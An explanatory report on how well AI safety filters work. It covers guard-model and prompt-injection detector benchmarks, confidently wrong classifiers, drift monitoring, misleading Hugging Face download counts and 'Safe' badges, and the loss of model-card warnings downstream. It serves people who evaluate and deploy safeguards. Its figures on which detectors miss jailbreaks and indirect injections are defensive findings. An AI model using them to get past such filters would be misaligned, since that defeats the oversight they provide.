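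To test detection of harmful requests, Waibl and colleagues used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some themselves, took others from earlier datasets and generated the rest with a language model. In a first run, a small model from the French company Mistral had a suspiciously high detection rate of about 97%. The language model that generated the prompts was also based on a Mistral model. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase the generated prompts, the small model's rate dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Even when testers are careful, their data can contain clues unrelated to harm that affect a detector's score.

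The jailbreak tests used harmful and harmless requests in the same kinds of disguise. If a filter flagged a disguised harmless request, that counted as an error. This design separates tools that recognize harm from tools that only recognize odd-looking prompts.

The leading guard models caught about 93–96% of harmful prompts and responses, with false-positive rates below 1%. General-purpose models did no better and took longer. False positives were far more common in jailbreak detection, where every dedicated detector flagged more than 25% of the harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, had the highest detection rate (95.3%) but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models.

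Two dedicated detectors again performed best on prompt injections, and one of them, PIGuard, caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The benchmark thus revises the finding in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) that general-purpose models were better than dedicated filters overall.

These numbers may not hold in a product. Waibl and colleagues left borderline content out of their tests of harmful content, so the 93–96% applies only to clear cases. The best guard model for prompts raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 300 harmless prompts, so its true false alarm rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if 1% of a site's messages were harmful, about half of the alarms would be false.

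The jailbreak result also needs care, because Prompt Guard 2 passed the 25% mark only because of one dataset, in which every harmless prompt is a version of a single sentence. A deployer who wants to block all disguised requests, whatever they contain, would also count many of the "false" alarms as correct.

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran a much larger test of 14 open models on 79,331 English texts. Recall, the share of harmful texts a model caught, ranged from 84% for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, to 16% for MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech classifier. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%.

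Qwen3Guard labels texts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and it ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful. If "controversial" counts as safe, recall falls from 84% to 47%, precision rises from 69% to 89%, and the model drops to tenth place. These figures imply that the share of harmless texts it flags falls from about 46% to about 7%. A developer who relies on the 84% recall figure but lets "controversial" texts through would miss more than half of the harmful texts in this test.

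Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. That view is defensible for some products, but a filter that flagged everything would rank first.

The labels on the test texts are a bigger problem. About 85% of the texts, including every harmless one, come from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Harsh and colleagues labeled these using scores from Perspective API, another automatic classifier, and called a text harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Guards therefore lost marks whenever they disagreed with that classifier. Each score was also an average for a prompt and its continuation, although the guards judged only the prompt. If a harmless prompt had an abusive continuation, a guard could be right to pass it and still be marked as missing a harmful text.

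Llama Guard 4's detection rate varied widely across datasets. The model caught 92–93% of the prompts in two small collections of plainly harmful requests, 63% of those in a third, human-labeled collection, and 22% in RealToxicityPrompts. Swearing isn't one of the model's 14 hazard categories, so some of the misses in RealToxicityPrompts probably reflect differences in policy. Such differences are less likely to explain why MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech detector, caught only 20% of the texts in the hate-speech category.

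Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7 and described the ranking as stable. The top three are stable, but Intel's Polite Guard, which was designed to detect rudeness rather than harm, falls from fourth place at the lowest cutoff to tenth at the highest. The benchmark is good evidence that guard models disagree widely, but weak evidence of how much harm any of them would miss in a given product.

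*CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), ran Qwen3Guard on 13 public datasets and averaged the results. Adding this third set of results makes it possible to compare Qwen3Guard's performance across several tests.

| Test | Model size and setting | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues, prompts | 8B, "controversial" counts as harmful | 5.1% | 0.0% |
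| Harsh and colleagues | 4B, "controversial" counts as harmful | 16.0% | 46%, by calculation |
| Harsh and colleagues | 4B, "controversial" counts as safe | 53.3% | 7%, by calculation |
| Faulkner and colleagues | 8B | 46% | 7% |

These rows could all be correct, because the studies tested different kinds of text. Waibl and colleagues used clear cases of harm, Harsh and colleagues used texts with doubtful labels, and at least four of the 13 datasets in the Microsoft study consist of indirect injections, which a guard for harmful content isn't designed to catch. But someone who read only the first row would expect an almost perfect filter, even though the last row would probably lead them to look for a different one.

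### Falconsai's filter on other images

Falconsai's filter scored 98.04% accuracy on unpublished images that probably resemble its training data. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, of which 683 were unsafe. It caught 278 of the unsafe images, missed 405 (59.3%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 371 safe ones. Its accuracy was 59.0%, with a precision of 91.2% and a recall of 40.7%. Labeling every image unsafe would have given a higher accuracy of 64.8%.

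The researchers work for the company that makes KidsNanny, a competing filter, and they acknowledge this as a direct conflict of interest. Their own product came first. But they had no obvious reason to favor one free competitor over another, and Falconsai's filter was well behind three other free filters, which caught between 68% and 78% of the same unsafe images.

The team's results for ShieldGemma 2 are less convincing. They imply that it flagged about 90% of safe images, compared with 8–10% in Google's own tests, which suggests a problem with the setup or a very different definition of "safe". The model's published accuracy also doesn't quite fit its precision and recall. The four figures for Falconsai's filter are all consistent with a single set of image counts.

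The misses could come from UnsafeBench's AI-generated pictures, or from its definition of sexual content, which may be broader than Falconsai's. Text inside the pictures explains very few of the misses, since only 25 images were unsafe mainly because of their text. A lower threshold would probably have caught more unsafe images.

An independent test would help settle the matter, but one is hard to find, even though the model has six million downloads a month. Riccio and colleagues were not selling a filter, but they tested three other classifiers. For now, it would be a mistake to treat 59% as the filter's general miss rate, and a worse one to assume that the filter is right 98% of the time on a new site.

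### What a usable score would include

A published score is usable elsewhere only if its author gives recall and the false-positive rate separately, along with the threshold and the number of items behind each rate. Unlike accuracy and precision, these two rates don't change merely because harmful items become rarer. Protect AI could meet this standard by stating that its detector, at the default setting, flagged about 920 of 9,910 harmless prompts and missed about 26 of 10,090 attacks. The company must already have had these counts, since it needed them to calculate precision and recall.

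The author would also have to name the sources of the test data and say whether the training data came from the same places. Protect AI describes its 20,000 prompts only as coming from "untrained datasets", so a deployer can't tell whether they included emails, computer code or long documents. An author with several sources could show how much the results vary by leaving each one out of training in turn, as Fomin did. This takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large guard model, because the author has to retrain the model for each source.

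The labeling rules and separate results for each kind of content belong on the card too. In Fomin's test, Protect AI's detector caught 100% of attempts to extract a password but only 8% of indirect injections, a difference that a single average can hide.

With this information, a deployer could estimate the share of harmful messages on their own site and use the formula above to predict how many alarms would be false. They could also check the false-positive rate directly. If the true rate is 9.3%, a sample of 300 harmless messages should produce about 28 false alarms, enough to notice.

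Checking a filter's recall takes far more work than checking its precision. If 1% of messages are harmful, someone has to read about 10,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones. Reading only the messages the filter flagged isn't enough, because the harmful messages it missed are all among the rest.

### Failing without a signal

This difficulty continues for as long as the tool is in use. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% keeps returning scores without any error message. Its operator can discover the decline only by comparing those scores with correct labels, which may arrive weeks later or never. In some services, privacy rules forbid staff to read users' messages. Faulkner and colleagues write that the operators of such a service can see what a filter decides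 but not whether it is right.

A classifier can remain confident even when it fails on new data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested simple classifiers based on word frequencies. On jailbreaks from the sources used in training, the best of these matched much larger models. On five new sources, all of them had F1 scores below 0.43, and 72% of the attacks received a confident verdict of "harmless".

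Confident mistakes defeat a common safeguard, in which a lightweight filter passes only its uncertain cases to a better model or a person, so the confident mistakes never reach either one. Because 97% of the prompts in the second test were attacks, its results provide much evidence about missed attacks but almost none about false alarms.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They added random noise to the embeddings to simulate updating the language model while keeping the old classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, about as accurate as a coin toss, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors.

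The experiment shows that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but not that ordinary updates cause this. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise of about 2% is enough to ruin the classifier. However, their formula adds that noise separately to each of the roughly 900 numbers in an embedding, so the total disturbance would be about 60% of the embedding's length. They also concede that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. A stand-alone classifier from a hub doesn't have this particular problem, because it comes with all the weights it needs.

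Leong tested a possible warning system. It compares a classifier's most recent scores, 100 of them in one version, with a stored sample of earlier ones. The measure of change is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

*D* = max<sub>*x*</sub> |*F*<sub>recent</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores no higher than *x*. If *D* exceeds a limit, the system raises an alarm. In simulations, it correctly detected a change in 86.8% of runs, after about 40 items on average.

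This was a fairly easy test, because most of the new prompts were harmful and most of the old ones harmless. With a realistic mixture of traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the system. The system also detects changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy, so it would miss new attacks that received the same low scores as harmless prompts. It needs access to those scores, which Mozilla.ai's software for Llama Guard doesn't return.

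Faulkner and colleagues instead had a second model read each message and predict whether the filter's verdict was correct. For Qwen3Guard, trusting every verdict would have been right 68% of the time on average, and the best version of the second model was right 79% of the time. But it did better than trusting every verdict on only 6 of the 13 datasets, and an operator without labeled data would not know whether their messages were more like those six or the other seven.

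## What download counts and scan badges show

Measuring a filter's errors takes more work than many developers can manage, so they look for quicker signs of quality. Hugging Face displays a download count on a model's page and the word "Safe" beside its files, and both are easy to mistake for such signs.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers as it sends out files. Most models consist of several files, so counting every request would record a single download several times. The site therefore counts only requests for certain "query files", usually the configuration file, config.json. When a developer runs the one-line sample code for Falconsai's filter, Hugging Face counts the request for this 724-byte file but not the request for the 343 megabytes of weights.

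A model's download count can rise even when nobody receives a file. Software that has already stored a model can check whether its copy is up to date by sending a HEAD request, which asks for details such as a file's size without fetching the file. Hugging Face counts that check as a download. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* also states that download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so repeated requests from one person all count. For datasets, however, Hugging Face treats everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download.

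A test server that reloads a classifier every hour adds 24 downloads a day, or 720 in 30 days, even if nobody uses the classifier's output. About 8,600 such servers could produce all of the 6.2 million monthly downloads of Falconsai's filter. A company, by contrast, might store one copy and use it to screen messages from 50,000 people. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a large deployment like this can count as just one download. It may not count at all in later months.

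Downloads of a copy on another page don't count toward the original model's total. This applies to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a copy of Meta's detector, and to HikmaAI's compressed version of Protect AI's detector. The Hugging Face count for Falconsai's filter probably also omits most of the 154.8 million runs on Replicate, which hosts its own copy.

Automatic requests can seriously inflate download counts. For example, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, note that automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M, which few people use. The researchers, some of them Hugging Face employees, therefore counted at most one download per user per day. By this measure, 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. By contrast, the page of a single audio model showed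 758 million downloads in one month, which led llama-anon, in *Report*, to ask whether the counter is faulty.

The counter can also miss real downloads. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer complains that the site counted none of a model's downloads until the developer added an unrelated dummy configuration file. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak describes the opposite problem and asks why an unused private model had 11 downloads. Someone replied that Hugging Face's own service for trying out models raised the count whenever it loaded one.

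A download count can't show how many people use a tool, whether any use it in a live product, or whether they are satisfied with it. A developer who tries a filter for an afternoon and deletes it may add as much to the count as one who relies on it for years. Publishers can pay Hugging Face for anonymized logs that distinguish users and types of request, but only for their own models, so a deployer choosing between two companies' filters can't get this information.

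### Download figures for safety tools

Monthly download counts for safety tools vary enormously, even for the same tool. The highest count here comes from Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025). The rest come from Hugging Face, including the pages for Meta's first detector of malicious prompts, *Prompt Guard 86M*, and the smaller of its two replacements, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*.

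| Tool | Downloads in the previous month | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Falconsai's image filter | 50.8 million (28 days) | February 2025 |
| Falconsai's image filter | 6,164,908 | June 2026 |
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 4,494,080 | September 2026 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 7,722 | May 2026 |
| Protect AI's main prompt-injection detector | 19,850 | December 2024 |
| Protect AI's main prompt-injection detector | About 293,000 | March 2026 |

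Middle East AI News took Falconsai's 50.8 million downloads as a sign of "community trust in the developer". That figure works out at about 21 requests per second, so many of the downloads were probably automatic. In June 2026 the figure was 88% lower. A loss of trust could explain the drop, but so could a few heavy users storing their own copies.

Companies also use these numbers in their marketing. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* presents 4.1 million downloads of the company's first detector as "widespread industry adoption" by security and AI professionals, though the public count doesn't show anyone's profession.

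Meta's first Prompt Guard missed almost four-fifths of attacks in Meta's own test at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Meta tells developers to switch to the new version. Yet the old version's monthly download count was about 580 times that of the smaller replacement. The two counts were taken four months apart, and the larger replacement may be more popular, so the ratio doesn't measure how many developers ignored Meta's advice. But it does show that a tool can have a high download count even when its maker no longer recommends it.

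Many of the old detector's downloads may come from programs that keep loading whichever model their developers first chose. Longpre and colleagues saw this with models from before 2023, and in some analyses they excluded all downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. That cutoff makes sense for measuring popularity, but for safety tools it could hide a problem, because old programs may still be using outdated filters to screen live content.

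All-time download totals can fall, although they should only grow and so be steadier than monthly figures. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), posted by a developer in June 2026, reports that the total for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model from Alibaba, fell from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904 in five days, a drop of 8.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total fell by 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue and its team was working on it, but didn't explain the cause. Until it does, subtracting one total from a later one is an unreliable way to measure any model's growth.

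### How counts steer choice

Hugging Face users can sort search results by downloads or likes. Wu and colleagues note that models near the top are easier to find and more likely to be reused, which can raise their counts further. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a review of earlier research, includes a finding from interviews that popularity affects developers' choices more than maintenance and quality do.

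Researchers rely on counts too. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a guide to choosing models, recommends considering downloads and likes alongside benchmark results. To test a tool that helps developers pick models, *PTMPicker* (2025) kept only models with at least 2,000 monthly downloads, aiming to include "well-maintained and widely adopted models". This left 5,069 of 543,949 models, fewer than 1%. Meta's first Prompt Guard would easily pass such a filter, but a new safety tool would probably fail it, even if the tool were accurate.

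A model's popularity seems to have little to do with published test results. Wu and colleagues compared the top 10% of their 66,909 models by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others. Including test results in the metadata made a negligible difference. A classifier trained on 26 features of a model's page and files, none of which measured accuracy, distinguished popular from unpopular models fairly well (AUC 0.861). Card length was its most important feature.

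These associations don't show whether longer cards attract users or authors write more about models that are already popular. Wu and colleagues left out repositories smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes), which probably excludes some small detectors. Likes aren't a substitute for downloads, since rankings by likes and by downloads had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

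*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether popular models are more accurate. The researchers took the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive, negative or neutral, and ran them on tweets, product reviews and financial news. The correlation between a model's download rank and its F1 rank was never above 0.27. Sentiment classifiers work much like text-based safety filters, so this is a good reason to doubt that the most downloaded filter is the best.

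Their most striking example is less convincing. german-sentiment-bert ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by F1 score on a set of easy tweets, but it is a model for German text and the tweets were in English. Its users may have been happy with it, though anyone who chose it for English comments because of its high download rank would have chosen poorly.

People can also fake popularity. In May 2026, someone uploaded a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, the imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the accounts that liked the page had names that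 looked machine-generated. The uploader had also copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face has since disabled access to the page.

### The "Safe" mark

Hugging Face scans files for malware because some model files can run hidden code on the computer that loads them. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the site checks every file with ClamAV, an antivirus program, each time an author saves a change. The site warns users if a scan finds a problem in any file. Two security companies provide further scans. JFrog's scanner looks for malicious behavior in model files, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face says Protect AI's scanner catches exploits in pickle, a Python file format that can contain executable code, and in other formats.

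Files that pass a hub's scans get the word "Safe" beside their names. The scans check for dangerous code and don't measure how well a classifier sorts pictures or texts, so a nudity filter that labeled every picture "normal" could pass them all.

The "Safe" mark also appears next to files that contain no model. On Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the file list for its prompt-injection detector, the license has the mark. In February 2025, every file on OpenAI community's *roberta-base-openai-detector*, the page of an old detector for text written by OpenAI's GPT-2, had the mark, including the model card. A model card with false claims about accuracy would get the same mark. Protect AI's *openai-community / roberta-base-openai-detector* (2024), a separate scan report on the same detector, contains little more than the verdict "Safe" and a list of files.

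A "Safe" scan badge is easier to mistake for a judgment of a model's quality when the model itself decides what is safe, though nobody knows how many developers make this mistake. Few people would read the same badge on a translation model as a judgment of its translations. "No malware found" would be a clearer label. Even developers who understand the badge can't tell from it whether a tool is outdated.

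### What counts are good for

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models and found that Hugging Face downloads correlated strongly with all the other usage data available to them, including data from OpenRouter, a service that runs models for paying customers. This is good evidence that download counts can reveal broad trends among language models. It is weaker evidence for safety tools, because Lambert and Brand left out classifiers and found that automatic requests inflate the counts of small models in particular.

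Download counts are most useful for deciding which tools to test first. The same flaw does more harm in a filter that screens millions of pictures than in one that hardly anyone uses, and a rough idea of a tool's reach is enough to rank them. Even if 99% of Falconsai's downloads in June 2026 were automatic, about 62,000 would remain. The page for hlyn-labs' small detector, *prompt-injection-judge-deberta-70m*, showed 39 downloads in a month. An independent tester who can run only one study should test Falconsai's filter.

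Downloads are also so concentrated that testing a few tools could cover most of the recorded use. Among the 1,207 sentiment classifiers, the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of downloads across the whole site. That probably overstates the concentration, since Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week. Those are still only about 0.3% of the 851,000 models they studied.

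A tester should add the downloads of copies and compressed versions to those of the original, because these versions are likely to share most of its flaws. Longpre and colleagues similarly credited downloads of adapted models to the models they came from. A low count is a poor reason to ignore a tool altogether, since a large platform could be running it from a single stored copy.

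## Whether warnings change how tools are used

An independent test of a popular filter helps its users only if they hear about the result, and the obvious place to tell them is the filter's model card. The card for OpenAI's GPT-2 output detector, which tries to recognize machine-written text, has included a warning against using the detector to accuse students of cheating with ChatGPT since May 2023 at the latest. Students are unlikely to read model cards, so the warning protects them only if developers and teachers act on it or pass it on.

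### A warning about accusing students

OpenAI released the detector in November 2019 along with the largest version of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The detector labels a text as real or fake and gives a score. OpenAI tested it on 5,000 web texts and 5,000 texts by GPT-2, using 510 tokens of each, and it classified about 95% correctly. The model card on the OpenAI community's page quotes OpenAI as saying that this was "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection". OpenAI wanted people to combine the detector with human judgment and other evidence.

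Suppose 10 of 100 essays are machine-written and the detector errs equally often on both kinds. At 95% accuracy, it flags on average 9.5 machine-written essays and 4.5 human-written ones, so about a third of the flagged students are innocent. At 90% accuracy, half are innocent, and at 80%, nearly 70% are.

Somebody added the warning about students later, as a separate sentence. Despite its name, the OpenAI community account belongs to Hugging Face staff, who use it to keep old models available. The commit history on the account's page dates the first full card to June and July 2022, more than two years after the upload and several months before ChatGPT came out. That card was 9.17 kilobytes. The page's file list shows that an edit proposed by the user raihankhan brought it to 9.43 kilobytes. The increase of about 260 bytes matches the length of the warning, which mentions ChatGPT, so this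 edit almost certainly added it.

The exact day of the edit is uncertain, but it must have been between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and May 2023, because in May 2024 the OpenAI community's page listed the next edit to the card as more than a year old. Shortly before the edit, another user had opened a report titled "Ethical issue(s)" on Hugging Face's discussion page for the detector, and that report may have prompted the edit. If so, the idea for the hub's most specific warning about this tool came from its users rather than from OpenAI or Hugging Face.

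The larger detector may have no such warning. Its version list in Protect AI's *openai-community / roberta-large-openai-detector* shows no comparable edit after the first model card.

The warning is also weaker than it looks. Its stated reason, that "this model might give inaccurate results in the case of ChatGPT-generated input," doesn't apply to a student who wrote an essay without ChatGPT and is wrongly accused of using it. That student's risk depends on how often the detector flags human writing, and the card doesn't list that rate separately. OpenAI addresses this danger more directly on its help site, where it tells teachers that a detector it tried to train labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. The 2019 detector's card on Hugging Face doesn't include that advice.

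The warning is also easy to miss because it is the second half of a paragraph headed "Direct Use". The section on misuse covers other matters, such as using the detector to help machine-written text escape detection. The sample code at the bottom of the card runs the detector on a text of about ten tokens, "Hello world! Is this content AI-generated?", which the detector labels real with a score of 0.80. This example encourages developers to use the tool as a general AI detector.

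### Who used the detector

The best-documented use in schools began around when the warning appeared. In January 2023, the education nonprofits Quill and CommonLit launched AI Writing Check, a free website where teachers could paste in an essay. *Quill.org and CommonLit Launch AI Writing Check Site* (Gault, 2023) reported that it was 80–90% accurate and could handle 100,000 essays a day. *Can Digital Tools Detect ChatGPT-Inspired Cheating?* (Klein, 2023) called it "essentially a teacher-tailored version" of OpenAI's detector. Teachers had reason to want their own version because, according to Klein, the original often crashed and its explanation of error rates was too technical for most educators.

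Quill and CommonLit may have launched AI Writing Check before anyone wrote the warning about ChatGPT. But OpenAI had published its verdict on the 95% figure in 2019, and AI Writing Check was less accurate than that. The nonprofits did give teachers a general caution that detectors make both kinds of error, along with a toolkit for using them responsibly.

OpenAI had built the model for GPT-2 and released it three years before ChatGPT, but its original purpose got lost. Gault's announcement credits the algorithm to "OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT", which a teacher could easily take to mean that it was made to recognize ChatGPT's writing. Fast Company drew that conclusion, describing the model as "designed to detect the output of ChatGPT and related systems" in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Nonprofits release free tool to detect AI-written student work*.

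There was some reason to use the detector on newer models. AI Weirdness' *Writing like a robot* reports that it was also fairly good at recognizing text from completely different models. This informal observation helps explain why people who knew what the tool was for still tried it on other text, but it is a much weaker basis for accusing a student.

Others promoted the tool for the same purpose. In an undated lecture, Papworth recommended it as an "OpenAI ChatGPT Detector for exams and corporations" and linked to an online demo and the model's page, which includes the card. SimilarLabs, a directory of AI tools, says the detector's users include teachers and administrators who screen student work. It adds that the results are not definitive proof of dishonesty.

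The demo was still running in July 2025. The file list in Hugging Face's *openai-detector* shows no changes for almost three years, so the demo had probably stayed the same since before ChatGPT. The title in Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Output Detector Demo* names GPT-2, but the introductory text, which SourceForge's *OpenAI Output Detector* quotes, has no caution about ChatGPT or students. A visitor who didn't know the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT would have had little reason to hesitate before using it.

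None of this proves that a teacher used this detector to accuse a student after the warning appeared. The documented accusations involve other tools or don't identify one. *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple* (Mollenkamp, 2023) describes William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, whose professor accused him partly because of a result from GPTZero, a rival detector. Quarterman was cleared after showing the edit history of a Google document. Such cases matter more now that detectors are common. *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024) reports that about two-thirds of teachers regularly use them.

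### Where warnings drop out

A developer can adopt a tool without opening its model card. Romulasry, a Drupal site owner who used Falconsai's classifier to block "bad images", had apparently followed a YouTube video. When the software failed, romulasry wrote to the video's maker and posted in the Drupal module's forum. If the video left out a limitation, romulasry would not have learned of it at any later step.

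Wrapper libraries can choose the model for the developer. Mozilla.ai's reference page *HarmGuard* describes a component that checks prompts and responses for harm, with a default model and a default threshold of 0.5. The page links to the model's card but lists no limitations. A developer who accepts the defaults may not know which model is running or what its author has said about it.

People who publish derivative models rarely copy the original model's warnings onto the new pages. HikmaAI compressed Protect AI's prompt-injection detector for use in "AI security gateways". On its model card, HikmaAI recommends a threshold of 0.85 and refers readers to the original card for training details, but doesn't mention any of the three limits listed there, such as the restriction to English. HikmaAI didn't retrain the model, so all three limits should still apply.

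Evidence of a tool's failures can also appear only on the page of a model derived from it. In *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, Storey and McCardle (2026) trained Protect AI's detector further and tested it before and after on 116 prompts. Their percentages imply that 60 of the prompts were attacks. The original detector caught 22 of these (36.7%) with no false alarms, and the retrained one caught 49 (81.7%) with one false alarm. The improvement may not carry over to other data, since the new training examples came from the same dataset as the test. But the original's users should know about its 36.7% recall on this test, because its own card reports 99.74%. The retrained model was downloaded 11 times in a month, so hardly any of them will have seen the result.

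Catalogues omit the most from the original warnings. Microsoft's Azure catalogue has its own description of the OpenAI community's detector, which leaves out the advice about students and OpenAI's conclusion that the tool is too weak to use alone. It describes the 10,000 test texts but doesn't give the result. The "Lifecycle" field reads "Generally available", which ordinarily means that a product is past its trial stage, so a reader could take it for an endorsement.

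The catalogue's entry for Falconsai's image filter has even less. Microsoft gives the license and instructions for sending pictures but omits Falconsai's advice to check whether the model suits the user's own data. Its sample request also changes how the model calculates its scores. Falconsai's code compares the two labels and picks the one with the higher score. Microsoft's example scores each label separately, so both scores or neither can be above 0.5. A developer who flags every picture with an "nsfw" score above 0.5 could therefore get different results from the same model, depending on whose example they copied.

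Smaller catalogues are less reliable. One shows OpenAI community's detector with a download count and code to copy but no warning. Another presents the detector as a language model made by Meta. AI Top Tools' *GPT-2 Output Detector* recasts OpenAI's test result as 95% accuracy on "a variety of text sources" and says the tool can be trusted. Developers should not choose a safety tool from such pages, but the pages can be easier to read than the original card.

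| Original tool | Reused in | Warnings on the original | Warnings that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 output detector | AI Writing Check | Too weak to use alone | A general caution about errors |
| GPT-2 output detector | Microsoft's catalogue | Too weak to use alone; not for accusing students over ChatGPT | None |
| Protect AI's detector | LLM Guard | Three limits | One |
| Protect AI's detector | HikmaAI's compressed version | Three limits | None, but a link to the original card |
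| Protect AI's detector | Storey and McCardle's retrained version | Three limits | None, but a new result showing low recall |
| Falconsai's image filter | Microsoft's catalogue | Check that it suits your data | None |

These six cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often warnings disappear. In all of them, though, the warning carried over only if someone chose to copy it, which the hub didn't require. Hugging Face links a derivative to its base model if the author fills in the right metadata field. A developer who follows the link can find the original warnings, but the link doesn't indicate that there are any.

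Other sites did repeat one caution. The demo's introduction, right above the text box, says that results become reliable only after about 50 tokens. SourceForge repeats this word for word, and SimilarLabs warns that short texts give unreliable results. Neither excerpted description includes the advice about students, which appears several paragraphs into a long card. This suggests that a warning is more likely to be repeated when it is next to the thing people use, but it is only one comparison, and a limit on length is also easier to repeat than advice about accusations.

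### What would count as an effect

People continued to promote the detector as a way to catch students despite the warning. That history can't show how many people the warning stopped, because a teacher who reads the card and decides against using the detector leaves no public trace, while a website built on it does. Counting visible misuse may therefore understate how well warnings work.

Download counts don't show whether a warning changes how people use a tool, since a good warning might persuade them to use it more carefully without changing the number of downloads. The millions of monthly downloads of Meta's first Prompt Guard suggest that Meta's advice to switch had limited reach, but they don't show what developers do when they read such advice.

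Even if browser warnings work very well, warnings on model cards may not, because the two reach different people at different times. When a browser flags a site as possibly fraudulent, it interrupts the person at risk at the moment of danger and makes them click to continue. A warning on a model card reaches a developer, perhaps months before a teacher relies on the tool, and the developer has to act on it to protect the teacher.

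Deprecation messages in package managers, the programs that install other people's code, are a closer match. Developers see them just after choosing a component, when they can still replace it. But a bad replacement for a filter may go unnoticed, unlike a bad replacement for a code package, which tends to produce errors. Warnings on safety tools will therefore probably change fewer decisions than deprecation messages do, unless they name a better alternative.

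A randomized trial could measure the effect of warnings. Hugging Face could have its software show a warning to a random half of the users who load a tool, then compare how many in each half switch to something else. Suppose 10% of users normally switch within a month and the warning raises this to 15%. By the standard formula, a trial with about 700 users in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hugging Face would also have to ask some users whether they had changed a threshold or added human review, because download logs don't record either.

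### Stronger means

According to Hugging Face, if an author adds the tag "not-for-all-audiences" to a model, visitors must click through a message before they can read its card. A similar notice could cover unreliable safety tools. Like the card, though, it would appear on the model's web page, which a program that loads the model never opens.

Other methods act on the files or on the software that loads them.

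| Method | Who encounters it | When | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on the card | Visitors to the page | Before or after choosing | Nobody opens the page |
| Click-through notice | Visitors to the page | Before reading the card | Nobody opens the page |
| Gated access | The person who requests the files | Once | Someone republishes the files without the gate |
| License term | Anyone who reads the license | Often only in a dispute | Nobody reads or enforces it |
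| Message at loading | The developer | Each time the program starts | It scrolls past in a log |
| Refusal to load without confirmation | The developer | When writing the program | A wrapper confirms on the developer's behalf |

With gated access, the hub releases the files only to users who have accepted the author's conditions. This guarantees that someone was shown the conditions, but that person may leave the company while the program keeps running. A gate also slows down independent testers who could find the next fault. OpenAI released its detector partly to support research, which a gate would have slowed.

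A license can make advice binding. The GPT-2 detector's MIT license allows almost any use, so a school that ignores the advice about accusing students doesn't break the license. A stricter license could forbid such accusations, but the author would still have to discover a violation and be willing to act on it, which is a lot to expect of someone who releases a model for free.

Of these methods, showing a warning when a model loads probably gives the most benefit for the effort. The loading software already fetches the configuration file, so an author could put a short warning in it for the software to print. Compressed and retrained versions might then inherit the warning, if their authors kept that part of the file. Warnings would have to be rare and specific, because developers who see one for every model will soon stop reading them.

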